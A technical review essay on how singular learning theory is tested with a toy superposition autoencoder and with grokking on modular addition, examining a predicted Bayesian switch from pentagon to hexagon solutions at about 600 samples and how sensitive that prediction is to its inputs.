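# Toy Models of Superposition and Grokking as Tests of Singular Learning Theory

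## The two toy systems and the theory being tested

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a theory of Bayesian learning for statistical models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same function. Sumio Watanabe developed it using algebraic geometry and set it out in a 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*. His central result describes how a Bayesian learner trades off fit against complexity. With little data, the learner puts most of its belief in simple solutions, even ones that fit rather badly. As data accumulate, its belief shifts, sometimes abruptly, to more complex solutions that fit better.

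People who train neural networks see abrupt changes too. The error stays level for thousands of steps and then drops, often because the network's internal structure has changed. The Bayesian jump might explain the training jump, but this is very hard to check in a large network, because nobody can list the solutions the network might settle into or compute how complex each one is. So most of the precise tests use two tiny systems whose solutions researchers can write down. One is a network that compresses several quantities into fewer dimensions and is trained to reconstruct them. The other learns to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock.

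Both toy systems are neural networks, which are functions with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Together these numbers make up one long list w. The loss L(w) measures how wrong the network's outputs are on average. Gradient training starts from random weights and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a small random batch of the data, which makes the path noisy. An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset.

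### The superposition autoencoder

Single neurons in real networks often respond to several unrelated things. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues looked for the smallest network that would show why. They proposed that networks store more features than they have dimensions, which they call superposition. A feature is a property of the input, such as a curve in an image or the mention of a particular person.

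Their network receives a list x of feature values. It multiplies x by a matrix W to get a shorter list, then uses the same matrix, transposed, to expand the short list back to full length. It adds a list of constants b, the biases, and replaces every negative number by zero (the operation ReLU):

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The network is an autoencoder, trained to reproduce its input. Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature in the small hidden space. The features are sparse, which means that each is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared difference between x and x′, with each feature weighted by its importance.

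Storing a feature lowers the loss, but overlap between its direction and another feature's raises the loss, because each feature then leaks into the other's output. Elhage and colleagues call these effects feature benefit and interference, and the balance between them determines which features the network stores. In a network without the ReLU, interference always raises the loss by at least as much as storing the extra feature lowers it, so the network keeps as many features as it has dimensions and drops the rest.

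The ReLU changes the calculation, as a case with two equally important features and one hidden dimension shows. Suppose the features have opposite directions, W = [1, −1], and the biases are zero. If only the first feature is active, the hidden value is x₁ and the outputs are x₁ and ReLU(−x₁) = 0, which are both correct. Errors arise only when both features are active. If each feature is active with probability q = 1 − S, the expected loss is q²/3. The alternative is to store the first feature perfectly and always output the average value for the second, which gives an expected loss of q/3 − q²/4. At q = 1 the alternative has the lower loss, 0.083 against 0.333, but at q = 0.1 its loss is about nine times that of superposition. The two losses are equal at q = 4/7, where the better arrangement switches abruptly. Elhage and colleagues found the same kind of crossing when they varied sparsity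 and importance together, both in exact formulas and in trained networks.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five features and two hidden dimensions, and the features formed geometric arrangements that depended on sparsity. On dense data the network kept only the two most important features, at right angles. At 80% sparsity it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. They also saw the loss fall in sudden steps during training, which they compared to jumps between energy levels.

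Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) analysed the version of the model that is useful for testing SLT, in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. They pushed sparsity to its limit, so that exactly one feature is active in each sample, made all features equally important, and used two hidden dimensions. With six features the network has only 18 parameters, twelve in W and six in b. In this limit they could write an explicit formula for the loss over the whole distribution of inputs, and they proved that certain regular polygons, or k-gons, are solutions where the gradient vanishes. The first two tests use these k-gons. *Emergent phases of superposition* (September 2026) studies the same network, again with equal importance for every feature.

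### Grokking on modular addition

The second system was discovered by accident, through long training. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) on some of the equations a ∘ b = c from an operation table and tested them on the rest. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. On division modulo 97, with half the table as training data, accuracy on the training equations was near perfect within a thousand steps. Accuracy on the unseen half stayed close to chance until about 100,000 steps and became near perfect only near a million. They called this late generalisation grokking.

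Two further findings matter for any theory of the delay. First, networks trained on less data took longer to generalise. For a table of permutations of five objects, with 25–30% of the table in the training set, removing one more percentage point increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%, while the time to fit the training set barely changed. Second, weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero, more than halved the data needed to generalise compared with most of the other interventions tested.

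Most later work uses addition modulo p. On a clock, for example, p = 12 and 9 + 5 = 2. There are p² possible questions, and the training fraction f is the share of them that the network trains on. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) used p = 113 and f = 30%, or about 3,800 of 12,769 questions, to train a one-layer transformer with strong weight decay. The network memorised the training set quickly and generalised after around 10,000 epochs. The paper then analysed the trained network to find out how it adds.

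It adds by rotation. Pick a frequency k and let w_k = 2πk/p. The calculation runs as follows.

1. The network turns a into cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a), a point on a circle, and does the same with b.
2. It multiplies these and combines the products by the school identities for the cosine and sine of a sum, which gives cos(w_k(a + b)) and sin(w_k(a + b)): the two rotations one after the other.
3. For each possible answer c it computes cos(w_k(a + b − c)). This equals 1 if c is the right answer and is smaller otherwise.
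4. It adds up the results over several frequencies and picks the largest total.

The last step, summing over several frequencies, widens the margin between the correct answer and the wrong ones. With one frequency and p = 113, the correct answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores cos(2π/113), about 0.998. The best wrong answer differs from one frequency to another, so the wrong answers partly cancel in the sum. The main network of Nanda and colleagues used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Replacing its outputs with a fitted sum of those five cosines lowered the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. This is strong evidence that they had found the algorithm and that the rest of the output was residue.

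Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for traces of it throughout training. They found that the network memorised the training data until epoch 1,400. The rotation mechanism then grew until epoch 9,400, while training and test loss both stayed flat. In the cleanup that followed, weight decay removed the memorised answers. Test loss fell suddenly during this cleanup, well after the mechanism was in place, so a theory of when grokking happens has to specify whether it is about the formation of the mechanism or the drop in test loss. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they could not use their measures to predict in advance when grokking would happen.

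Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, simplified the system further, to two layers with squaring as the only nonlinearity, and gave exact cosine weights that solve the task. Ordinary gradient descent finds nearly the same weights. His networks grok without weight decay or any other explicit regularisation, whereas those of Nanda and colleagues did not. The million-step run of Power and colleagues also had no weight decay. Weight decay speeds up grokking in all this work, but it cannot be the only cause.

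The system is useful for testing SLT because a network can answer every training question correctly in two quite different ways. The memorising solution stores the answers one by one, while the generalising solution uses the rotation algorithm. Their training losses are nearly the same, so anything that clearly distinguishes them on the training data must be some other quantity, and SLT proposes one.

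### The posterior, and why networks are singular

Bayesian learning begins with a prior φ(w), a probability distribution over parameters before any data arrive. After n samples, the posterior gives each w a weight proportional to

exp(−n Lₙ(w)) φ(w),

where Lₙ is the average loss on those n samples (strictly, the average negative log-likelihood, which for squared error comes to the same thing up to scale and a constant). Low loss earns a high weight, and the factor n makes the penalty for a given loss harsher with every new sample. Nothing moves here and there are no steps. The posterior is a whole landscape of belief for each n.

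Textbook statistics mostly deals with regular models. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) gives two conditions for a model to be regular. Different parameters must give different distributions over outputs, and the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the outputs respond to small parameter changes, must be positive definite everywhere, so that a small change in any direction affects the outputs. A model that fails either condition is singular. In a regular model, the loss near its minimum looks like a bowl, and with more data the posterior becomes a narrower bell curve around the bottom.

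The bowl picture fails for both toy systems because a continuous range of parameters can give the same function. In the autoencoder with two hidden dimensions, rotating all the columns of W by the same angle leaves their dot products, and therefore WᵀW, unchanged, so a whole circle of parameters is equivalent. If the network ignores a feature and that feature's bias is negative, changing the bias to any other negative value keeps that feature's output at zero. In Gromov's network, doubling the weights into a hidden unit and dividing the weights out of it by four leaves the function unchanged, because the unit squares its input. The minima of such models form curves and surfaces, sometimes with corners where several of them cross.

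### The learning coefficient

SLT replaces the bowl by a question about volume. Take a solution w* and allow a small excess loss ε. How much of the parameter space near w* has a loss within ε of the loss at w*? Call that volume V(ε). As ε shrinks towards zero, Watanabe proved, the volume follows the law

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m is a whole number, the multiplicity, which in the simplest cases is 1. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so that a great many settings near w* are almost as good as w* itself and the learner need not specify the parameters finely. In that sense the solution is simple. Lau and colleagues put it in bits: halving an already small tolerance costs λ more bits of description.

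Two losses with a single parameter show the difference. If L(w) = w², the excess loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, so V(ε) = 2ε^(1/2) and λ = 1/2. If L(w) = w⁴, the condition is |w| < ε^(1/4), so V(ε) = 2ε^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the first interval has width 0.0002 and the second has width 0.02, which is 100 times wider, and this ratio grows as ε falls. Multiplying the first loss by 100, to get L(w) = 100w², makes its interval ten times narrower but leaves λ at 1/2.

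If the loss is quadratic in all d directions around its minimum, the exponents add up to λ = d/2, so the complexity of a regular model depends only on its number of parameters. Directions in which the loss stays flat contribute nothing. The 18-parameter autoencoder would have λ = 9 if it were regular, but its rotational symmetry alone lowers this to at most 8.5. The logarithmic factor appears where flat lines cross. For example, L(w₁, w₂) = w₁²w₂² is minimized along both axes, and the region where L ≤ ε in the square from −1 to 1 has area 2ε^(1/2)(2 − log ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

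"Simple" here means simple for this particular network to express, which may not match what looks simple to a person. Lau and colleagues give an example with one parameter, f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ can be as plain as you like and f₂ is a random lookup table. The plain function has λ = 1/2 and the lookup table has λ = 1/16, so this model is biased towards the table. They offered the example partly in answer to Joar Skalse, a critic of SLT, who had objected that it is circular to explain a network's bias towards simple functions by its bias towards low λ, and they accepted his objection. The elegance of the rotation algorithm therefore doesn't show that it has a lower λ than memorisation, which has to be calculated or measured.

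### Free energy and the switch between two solutions

To compare two solutions, divide the parameter space into regions, one around each, and add up the posterior weight in each region. The free energy F of a region is the negative logarithm of that sum, so low free energy means much weight. Watanabe's formula, in the local form that Chen and colleagues use, is

F ≈ nL + λ log n + c,

with L the loss at the region's best solution, λ its learning coefficient, and c now a constant for everything that does not grow appreciably with n.

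The middle term, λ log n, comes from the volume of parameters with nearly minimal loss. The weight exp(−nL(w)) is negligible once the excess loss is much larger than 1/n, so the integral depends mainly on the volume of parameters with excess loss up to about 1/n. By the volume law, this volume is roughly n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm is λ log n. For L = w², the integral of exp(−nw²) is √(π/n), and its negative logarithm is ½ log n plus a constant, as expected for λ = ½.

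Let α and β be two solutions. They have equal free energy when

nL_α + λ_α log n + c_α = nL_β + λ_β log n + c_β.

Collect the terms on one side, writing ΔL for L_β − L_α and likewise for the others:

nΔL + Δλ log n + Δc = 0.

The n that solves this is the critical sample size. Chen and colleagues call the change of order a Bayesian phase transition (a Bayesian transition for short). Suppose β fits better but is more complex, so that ΔL is negative and Δλ is positive. For small n the logarithmic term dominates and α holds more of the posterior. For large n the term linear in n dominates and β holds more. If β is better on all three terms, it holds more of the posterior from the start and there is no transition.

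The effect of the constant depends on the sizes of ΔL, Δλ and Δc. Chen and colleagues found that in the autoencoder ΔL is of the order of 0.01, while Δλ and Δc are of the order of 1. If, for illustration, ΔL = −0.01 and Δλ = 1, the switch comes at n ≈ 647 without the constant and at n ≈ 878 with Δc = 2. The constant leaves the direction of the switch unchanged but raises the sample size by about a third. This is awkward because the constant is the part of the formula that theorists understand least. It includes the density of the prior at each solution, so it depends on a choice the experimenter makes. The formula is also meant for large n, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge a tension in applying it to a switch at modest n. Only an experiment can settle whether a given n is large enough.

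If the two solutions fit the data equally well, as memorising and generalising networks nearly do on their training set, ΔL is about zero and only the λ term and the constant remain. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) starts from this case. The solution with the smaller λ eventually holds more of the posterior, and its log posterior odds over the other solution grow like log n. Modular addition does not quite meet the theory's assumptions, however. The theory assumes samples drawn independently from an inexhaustible source, but Cullen and colleagues draw without replacement from an addition table with p² entries, so with p = 113, n cannot exceed 12,769.

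### Samples are not training steps

In all of these formulas, n is the number of data points, not the number of training steps. The two are easy to confuse because a plot of a Bayesian transition against n looks much like a plot of a loss curve against time. Grokking happens on a fixed dataset, so n stays the same throughout training.

The free energy has no term for how long training takes to reach a solution, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the memorising solution has a λ larger by 10 than the generalising one, both fit the data perfectly, and n is 3,800. Ignoring constants, the free energies differ by 10 × log 3,800, or about 82, so the posterior favours the generalising solution by a factor of more than 10³⁵ as soon as the dataset is fixed. Yet the network memorises first and may keep that solution for ten thousand epochs.

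There are still reasons to expect a link between training and the posterior. Cullen and colleagues note that SGD with a constant step size often behaves like random sampling from a softened version of the posterior, so given enough time it should end up where the posterior weight is. The time needed depends on the path. Chen and colleagues state that Bayesian transitions and abrupt changes during training (training transitions) need not be related, since posterior weight may shift from one region to another while a high loss barrier keeps training from crossing between them. They propose a weaker, one-way conjecture, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that every training transition has an underlying Bayesian transition between the same two solutions.

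### Estimating λ from a trained network

Theorists have derived exact values of λ for only a few kinds of model, because the algebra is hard. For other models, researchers rely on the estimator of Lau and colleagues, first posted in 2023 and published in 2025 at AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics. It randomly perturbs the trained weights and measures how much the loss rises.

1. Take the trained weights w* and record their loss Lₙ(w*).
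2. Set up a distribution over nearby weights, proportional to exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). The number β = 1/log n softens the posterior, and γ is the strength of a spring that holds w near w*.
3. Start at w* and take many small steps. Each step follows the gradient of the loss on a random batch, adds the pull of the spring, and then adds random noise. The method is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, in effect SGD with deliberate noise, and after a while it visits weights about as often as the distribution prescribes.
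4. Throw away the early steps, during which the loss is still climbing, and average the loss over the rest.
5. Subtract Lₙ(w*) and multiply by n/log n. The result is the estimated learning coefficient.

The one-parameter losses again show why this works. Under a distribution proportional to exp(−nβw²), the average of w² is 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. For the loss w⁴, the corresponding average is 1/(4nβ), which gives 1/4. The choice β = 1/log n comes from a theorem of Watanabe's. At that β, the average of nLₙ agrees with the free energy in its two leading terms, so subtracting nLₙ(w*) and dividing by log n isolates λ.

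If the sampler's steps are too small, it does not get far enough and the estimate comes out low; if they are too large, the sampler becomes unstable. If it finds a place with lower loss than w*, the estimate can be negative. A stiffer spring prevents that, but a spring that is too stiff outweighs the loss, and the estimate then reflects the spring. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) states that the sampled region should cover the minimum in question but not its neighbours. Lau and colleagues only conjecture that the spring leaves λ unchanged under suitable conditions. The estimator did well when they checked it against known values in deep linear networks. For networks without known values, they advise comparing estimates made under the same settings and not relying on any single number.

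### Three questions for each test

The formulas above make different predictions, and a test that confirms one may not test the others. The first question for each case is therefore whether the theory predicted the direction of the transition, meaning which solution replaces which. For a Bayesian transition, predicting the direction requires only the signs of ΔL and Δλ, provided the constants are modest, so even a rough estimate of λ may be enough.

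Determining the critical sample size as well is much more demanding, because it requires the sizes of ΔL and Δλ, a value for Δc, and an n large enough for the formula to hold.

The free-energy formula does not include training time, so predicting how many steps a network takes to move from one solution to another requires additional information, such as the height of the barrier between the solutions, the amount of noise in SGD, or the equations of training.

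For each answer, this report also checks where the inputs came from. If a researcher derives λ and L by algebra and then watches the posterior switch where the equation predicts, the theory has passed a test it could have failed. The test is much weaker if λ comes from running the estimator on the same networks whose transition it is meant to explain, and weaker still if someone has tuned the step size or the spring until the curve looked right. Grokking research in general is prone to this problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, notes that researchers typically derive their measures of progress from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Such a measure can describe a transition very well without being able to predict one.

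## Polygon solutions in the Bayesian posterior: a switch predicted near 600 samples

For the autoencoder with six features and two hidden dimensions, Chen and colleagues derived the loss and learning coefficient of two competing solutions algebraically, without using a trained network. From these two main inputs to the switch equation, they calculated a critical sample size of 601. When they sampled the posterior, the switch appeared at a sample size between 600 and 700. Predictions about neural networks are rarely this definite, so it is worth checking which inputs produced the number and how much it changes when one of them does.

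### The loss with one active feature

In the high-sparsity limit, each sample has one active feature i, picked at random, with a value x between 0 and 1. The hidden vector is then xWᵢ, where Wᵢ is the i-th column of W, an arrow in the plane. The outputs are

- for feature i itself, ReLU(|Wᵢ|² x + bᵢ), which ought to equal x;
- for every other feature j, ReLU((Wᵢ·Wⱼ) x + bⱼ), which ought to equal 0.

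The loss is the average of the summed squared errors, so it includes both distortion of the active feature and leakage into the others. Leakage depends on the angle between two columns. If they are at least 90° apart, their dot product is zero or negative, and the ReLU removes the leak as long as the bias is not positive. If they are closer, their dot product p is positive, but a negative bias b can still remove some of the leak. For b between −p and 0, the squared leak averages (p + b)³/(3p) over all values of x. The negative bias also lowers the feature's own output, which adds distortion.

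Four arrows fit in the plane with neighbours at right angles, so the network can store four features perfectly, with columns of length 1 and biases of zero. It outputs zero for the other two. Each ignored feature adds 1/18, about 0.056, to the loss, because the feature is active one time in six and x² averages 1/3 when it is. The four-feature arrangement therefore has a loss of 2/18, or 0.111. Storing a fifth feature removes its 1/18 from the loss but forces some columns to within 72° of each other.

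### Why regular polygons are stationary points

Gradient descent slows or stops where the gradient is zero. When the columns form a regular polygon with one corner per feature, and all have the same length and bias, turning one column towards its left neighbour increases the leakage on that side and reduces it by the same amount on the right, so the gradient with respect to the angles is zero. The conditions on lengths and biases are the same at every corner, which leaves two equations in two unknowns, the common length and bias. Chen and colleagues solved them numerically. For five features the only admissible solution has length 1.170 and bias −0.282; for six it has length 1.321 and bias −0.618.

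In the pentagon, an active feature with value x comes out as 1.370x − 0.282, so values below 0.21 become 0 and a value of 1 comes out as 1.09. Each neighbouring output receives 0.423x − 0.282, which is positive only for x above 0.67 and never exceeds 0.14. The hexagon is less accurate, since values below 0.35 become 0, a value of 1 comes out as 1.13, and leaks into neighbours reach 0.25.

Ignoring a feature adds 1/18 to the loss. In units of 1/18, each feature in the pentagon adds 0.0475 and each feature in the hexagon adds 0.1446, about three times as much. But a network with six features that uses the pentagon must also ignore one, which adds 1. Its total is 5 × 0.0475 + 1 = 1.237, against 6 × 0.1446 = 0.867 for the hexagon. Dividing by 18 gives the losses in the paper, 0.06874 and 0.04819.

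The pentagon remains a stationary point in the larger network because the sixth feature is dead. Its column is zero and its bias is negative, so its output is zero for every input and stays zero under a small enough change to either. The gradient with respect to that column and bias is therefore zero, and the sixth feature does not affect the other five columns.

Chen and colleagues mark variants of the k-gons with superscripts. A plus marks an ignored feature with a positive bias, for which the network always outputs the same small constant. The best constant is 1/12, the feature's average value, and using it lowers the loss by 1/144. The 5⁺-gon is a pentagon plus a constant output for the sixth feature, with a loss of 0.06180. A minus, which occurs only on 4-gons, marks a corner whose feature is silenced by a large negative bias. Each minus adds 1/18 to the loss. The 4⁺⁻-gon, for example,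 has one silenced corner, one ignored feature with a constant output and one without. For six features the catalogue has 18 families: fifteen kinds of 4-gon, the 5-gon, the 5⁺-gon and the 6-gon. Chen and colleagues do not claim it is complete.

### Counting the learning coefficient

Near these polygons the loss is flat in some directions and rises quadratically in all the others, so λ is half the number of quadratic directions.

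Around the 6-gon, the loss is flat in only one of the 18 directions, the one that rotates the whole figure. Chen and colleagues confirmed from the matrix of second derivatives that the loss rises in the other 17, so λ = 17/2 = 8.5.

Around the 5-gon, the rotation is still flat, as are the two coordinates of the dead column and its bias. The other 14 directions are quadratic, so λ = 7. Storing the sixth feature fixes three more parameters and raises λ by 3/2.

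For the 5⁺-gon, the count returns to 17 and λ to 8.5. The sixth output is now always on, so changing its bias makes the constant guess worse, and a nonzero sixth column lets the other features leak into that output. A constant guess for one feature therefore adds as much complexity as storing that feature properly, but lowers the loss by much less.

| Solution | Loss | λ | ½‖w‖² |
|---|---|---|---|
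| 5-gon | 0.06874 | 7 | at least 3.624 |
| 5⁺-gon | 0.06180 | 8.5 | 3.628 |
| 6-gon | 0.04819 | 8.5 | 6.378 |

This treatment doesn't work for the 4-gons. Their neighbouring columns are exactly at right angles and their biases are exactly zero, which puts them at the point where the ReLU turns on, so the second derivatives depend on the direction of approach. Even for a network with only four features, Chen and colleagues could only narrow λ to 4, 4.5, 5 or 5.5. For six features they used the estimator instead, which gave about 5.3 for the plain 4-gon. So the switch from pentagon to hexagon is the only one in this model that has exact inputs on both sides and a chance of showing up in the posterior.

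They also ran the estimator on the solutions with known λ. It gave 7.7 for the 5-gon, 9.0 for the 6-gon and 9.9 for the 5⁺-gon, with standard deviations between 0.6 and 1.3. All three estimates are too high, and they don't reproduce the exact tie between the 5⁺-gon and the 6-gon, but the 5-gon still comes out as the simplest.

### From the table to 601

The remaining input is Δc, the difference between the constant terms. Chen and colleagues chose a standard normal prior on each parameter, so the negative log prior density is ½‖w‖² plus a constant. The hexagon has longer columns and larger biases than the pentagon, so its prior density is lower. The difference in negative log prior density is 6.37767 − 3.62417 = 2.7535, which they took as the whole of Δc.

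With ΔL = −0.02055 and Δλ = 1.5, the switch equation becomes

−0.02055 n + 1.5 log n + 2.7535 = 0,

and the solution is n ≈ 601. At that sample size the hexagon's better fit is worth 12.35 units of free energy. Its extra complexity costs 9.60 and its place in the prior costs 2.75.

The equation also gives the width of the transition. The 5-gon should be ten times as probable as the 6-gon at about n = 471, and a tenth as probable at about n = 727. The 5⁺-gon should never be the most probable solution. It would overtake the 5-gon only near n = 1,590, and the 6-gon, which has the same λ and a lower loss, is more probable than the 5⁺-gon from about n = 200.

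### What the sampler found

To check this, Chen and colleagues drew parameters from the posterior with the No-U-Turn sampler (NUTS). NUTS treats the current parameters as the position of a puck on the landscape of the negative log posterior. It gives the puck a random push, follows its path until the path starts to double back, and picks a point on the path as the next sample. After many pushes, the number of samples in each region should be proportional to the region's posterior weight.

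For each n they generated ten datasets and ran six chains on each from random starting points. They discarded the first 500 steps of each chain and kept every tenth of the next 5,000, which gives 3,000 parameter settings per dataset. They classified each setting by the number of corners in the outline of its six columns and the number of positive biases, then plotted the share of each type against n.

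The pentagon had the largest share up to about n = 600 and the hexagon from about n = 700. The sorting rule is crude, since a setting can have five corners without being close to a regular pentagon. As a check, they removed differences due only to rotation or relabelling and applied t-SNE, which places similar items close together on a flat map. They looked at individual settings in each cluster at several sample sizes. Above n = 400 the samples were close to known polygons. The 5⁺-gon was present but rare, as predicted.

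They also ran smaller versions. With four features the square reconstructs everything, and it held the largest share at every n. The theory was very unlikely to fail this test, because no other polygon fits as well. With five features the pentagon replaced the square, and the 4⁺-gon never led although it fits better than the plain 4-gon. The 4⁺-gon lowers the loss by 0.01 and raises λ by 1, so by the equation it would overtake the square only after about 650 samples, and the pentagon takes over long before that. The square's λ could be anything from 4 to 5.5, so with the same kind of prior term, the predicted switch to the pentagon lies anywhere from 186 to 383 samples.

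### How much each input contributes

The hexagon fits better than the pentagon and is more complex, and it replaces the pentagon as n grows under every reasonable variation of the inputs. The predicted switch point of 601 is much less robust. The results below come from solving the equation again with one input changed at a time.

| Change | Critical sample size |
|---|---|
| none | 601 |
| no prior term | 445 |
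| dead bias of the 5-gon at −1 | 573 |
| dead bias of the 5-gon at −2 | 488 |
| estimated λ for both solutions | 539 |
| λ = 9 for both, as in a regular model | 134 |
| loss halved, prior term kept | 1,316 |
| loss halved, no prior term | 1,010 |

The regular-model row is the best evidence for SLT. Measuring complexity by the number of parameters would give both solutions λ = 9, since they belong to the same network. The complexity terms would then cancel, only the prior would disfavor the hexagon, and the switch would come at n = 134. In the posterior samples, the pentagon still led at n = 500. The prediction therefore has to account for the pentagon's flat directions, which the learning coefficient does.

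The prior term shifts the predicted switch by about 150 samples. It is less precise than its four decimal places suggest, because the value for the 5-gon is a lower bound. The dead bias can be any negative number, and the calculation sets it to practically zero, where the prior density is highest. Typical posterior samples have a more negative dead bias, which raises the 5-gon's free energy and moves the switch to a smaller sample size. Accounting for this alone could therefore only lower the equation's prediction of 601 samples.

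A larger problem is a factor of two in the loss. Chen and colleagues define the model by a likelihood proportional to exp(−½‖x − x′‖²), so the negative log-likelihood of a sample is half its squared error. But they tabulate the full squared error as the loss and use it undivided to predict the switch at 601 samples. Their description of the sampling experiment refers back to the likelihood with the ½. If the sampler used that likelihood, ΔL should be halved to −0.01028, which moves the predicted switch to 1,316, about twice the observed value.

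Either the sampling code left out the ½ and the prediction was as good as it looks, or the code included it and the agreement is a coincidence. The published text does not show which is true. Chen and colleagues list code alongside the paper, and running the sampler with and without the ½ would answer the question.

At n = 1,000, the formula with undivided losses predicts that the hexagon should outweigh the pentagon by about 1,700 to one and the 5⁺-gon by about 50,000 to one, so 3,000 settings should include a couple of pentagons and no 5⁺-gons. Chen and colleagues describe a separate, minor cluster of pentagons in one such run and a small number of 5⁺-gons. The sampled posterior therefore seems more mixed than the formula allows. This could happen if the sampler had halved the loss, but also if chains were slow to leave a minor solution. The halved formula also fits poorly at this sample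 size, because it puts the pentagon ahead by 17 to one, whereas the hexagon was clearly dominant in the samples. With the prior as the only constant, neither version fits the whole curve.

This points to the constant terms that the calculation leaves out. Near the switch, each unit of Δc moves the critical sample size by about 55. Counting the arrangements of features adds only 0.18 to Δc, since six features can sit on a hexagon in 120 cyclic orders and the pentagon has 144 once the choice of ignored feature is included. The size of the pentagon's flat region matters more. For the dead column to have no effect, its dot product with each live column must stay below 0.282, which confines it to a patch around the origin with an area of about 0.21. Under the prior, a column falls there about 3% of the time. The negative logarithm of that probability is about 3.5, which is larger than the prior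 term of 2.75 and works in the opposite direction. The steepness of the loss in the quadratic directions also matters, since it changes the volume without changing λ.

Chen and colleagues assume that the prior makes the leading contribution to the constant, but the estimate of the patch makes this doubtful. The experiment is good evidence that the posterior moves from pentagon to hexagon at a sample size in the hundreds, and that λ is needed to explain why the switch takes so many samples. It is weak evidence that the free-energy formula can predict the switch to within a hundred samples.

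### Below 400 samples

The theoretical and sampled curves also resemble each other in places below n = 400. Chen and colleagues warn against reading much into this, for reasons that concern both curves.

As n falls, the posterior spreads out and more samples lie far from any stationary point. Some lie near the border between two regions, where the corner count is nearly arbitrary. The 4-gons with silenced corners also begin to hold noticeable weight, and there may be other poorly fitting solutions, not yet catalogued. A sample labelled "4-gon" therefore may not resemble the square whose loss and λ went into the formula.

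The theoretical predictions no longer use exact inputs, because all the switches predicted in this range involve 4-gons, whose λ for six features comes from the estimator. For the switch from 4⁺ to 5, Chen and colleagues use Δλ = 2, close to the difference between the two estimated values, and get a critical sample size of about 380. If we instead use the pentagon's exact λ of 7 and keep the estimate of 5.76 for the 4⁺-gon, Δλ is 1.24 and the switch moves to 237. The estimate of 5.76 has a standard deviation of 1.5, which is larger than this Δλ. With this much freedom in Δλ, a curve can match the samples even if the theory is wrong.

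At very large sample sizes, such as n = 4,000, the posterior is so concentrated around each polygon that the chains rarely move between them. Most started near the 5⁺-gon and stayed there, so the hexagon's share depended mainly on how many chains started near it. For six features, the usable sample sizes range from about 400 to somewhere above 1,000, which includes the one predicted switch with exact inputs.

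### More features and more dimensions

The results for two hidden dimensions extend to some other numbers of features. Chen and colleagues proved that the 7-gon and 8-gon are also stationary, with λ = 10 and λ = 11.5, so each new corner again adds 3/2. Beyond eight features, the regular polygon with a corner for every feature is mostly no longer a solution. They checked every number from 9 to 203 that is not a multiple of four and found no solution.

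Their loss formulas imply a testable prediction for seven features. The same equation, with their values and the same kind of prior term, puts the switch from the hexagon to the heptagon near n = 2,860. The predicted switch is this late because the loss difference is only 0.0057. It may be too late for the sampler, which had already broken down at n = 4,000 with six features.

With eight equally important features in two dimensions, a regular octagon has a higher loss (2.773) than a heptagon that ignores the eighth feature (2.749), in units of the loss from ignoring one feature. The octagon is also more complex, so the posterior won't favor it at any sample size.

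Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, studied this choice between storing and discarding features in much larger networks. They trained the autoencoder on 10,000 features, with about 50 active in each input, and varied the number of hidden dimensions. When there were few dimensions, some columns had nearly equal lengths of order one and the rest had lengths close to zero. Which features were stored was arbitrary, since all had the same statistics. As the number of dimensions grew, the fraction of features stored rose smoothly and reached 1 at a critical width.

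They explain this by comparing the loss from discarding a feature, which is fixed whatever the width, with the interference from storing it, which increases with the number of active features and decreases with the width. The two balance at a width roughly proportional to the number of active features times the logarithm of the ratio of all features to active ones. For 50 active features out of 10,000, their approximate formula gives a critical width of about 265. The loss hardly improves with extra dimensions until the width reaches this value, then falls roughly in inverse proportion to the width. The measured boundary followed this scaling.

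Part of the polygon picture still holds at the larger scale, since a pentagon in a network with six features is also a group of equal columns plus a discarded one. Guo and colleagues note that discarded features usually end training with negative biases. A small positive bias would be slightly better, but an output that is always off has no gradient to correct it. In this respect their networks resemble the small model's 5-gon more than its 5⁺-gon.

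The polygons do not carry over to models with more than two hidden dimensions. The loss formula of Chen and colleagues holds for any number of hidden dimensions, but their proofs that polygons are stationary depend on ordering the columns around a circle, which is possible only in two dimensions. Small models with a few more dimensions settle into other regular shapes. In the large networks, Guo and colleagues reproduced the trends in the loss while treating the overlaps between columns as random noise, so the exact geometry matters little there.

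Their transition is not Bayesian either. It happens as the width changes, and their theory concerns the arrangement with the lowest loss over the whole distribution of inputs. The theory contains no sample size, and they list the loss on a finite dataset among the things they did not study. A transition in the sample size n might still exist in these networks. If the counting argument holds in m dimensions, each discarded feature frees its m coordinates and its bias, which lowers λ by (m + 1)/2. That is 3/2 in the plane and about 133 at a width of 265. A Bayesian learner with few samples would then discard features that the lowest-loss solution stores, and the boundary between partial and full storage would shift to larger widths as the data became scarcer. Testing this would require the λ of the large arrangements, where the flat directions are much harder to count than in a hexagon.

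## Polygon solutions during training: which changes occur and in what order

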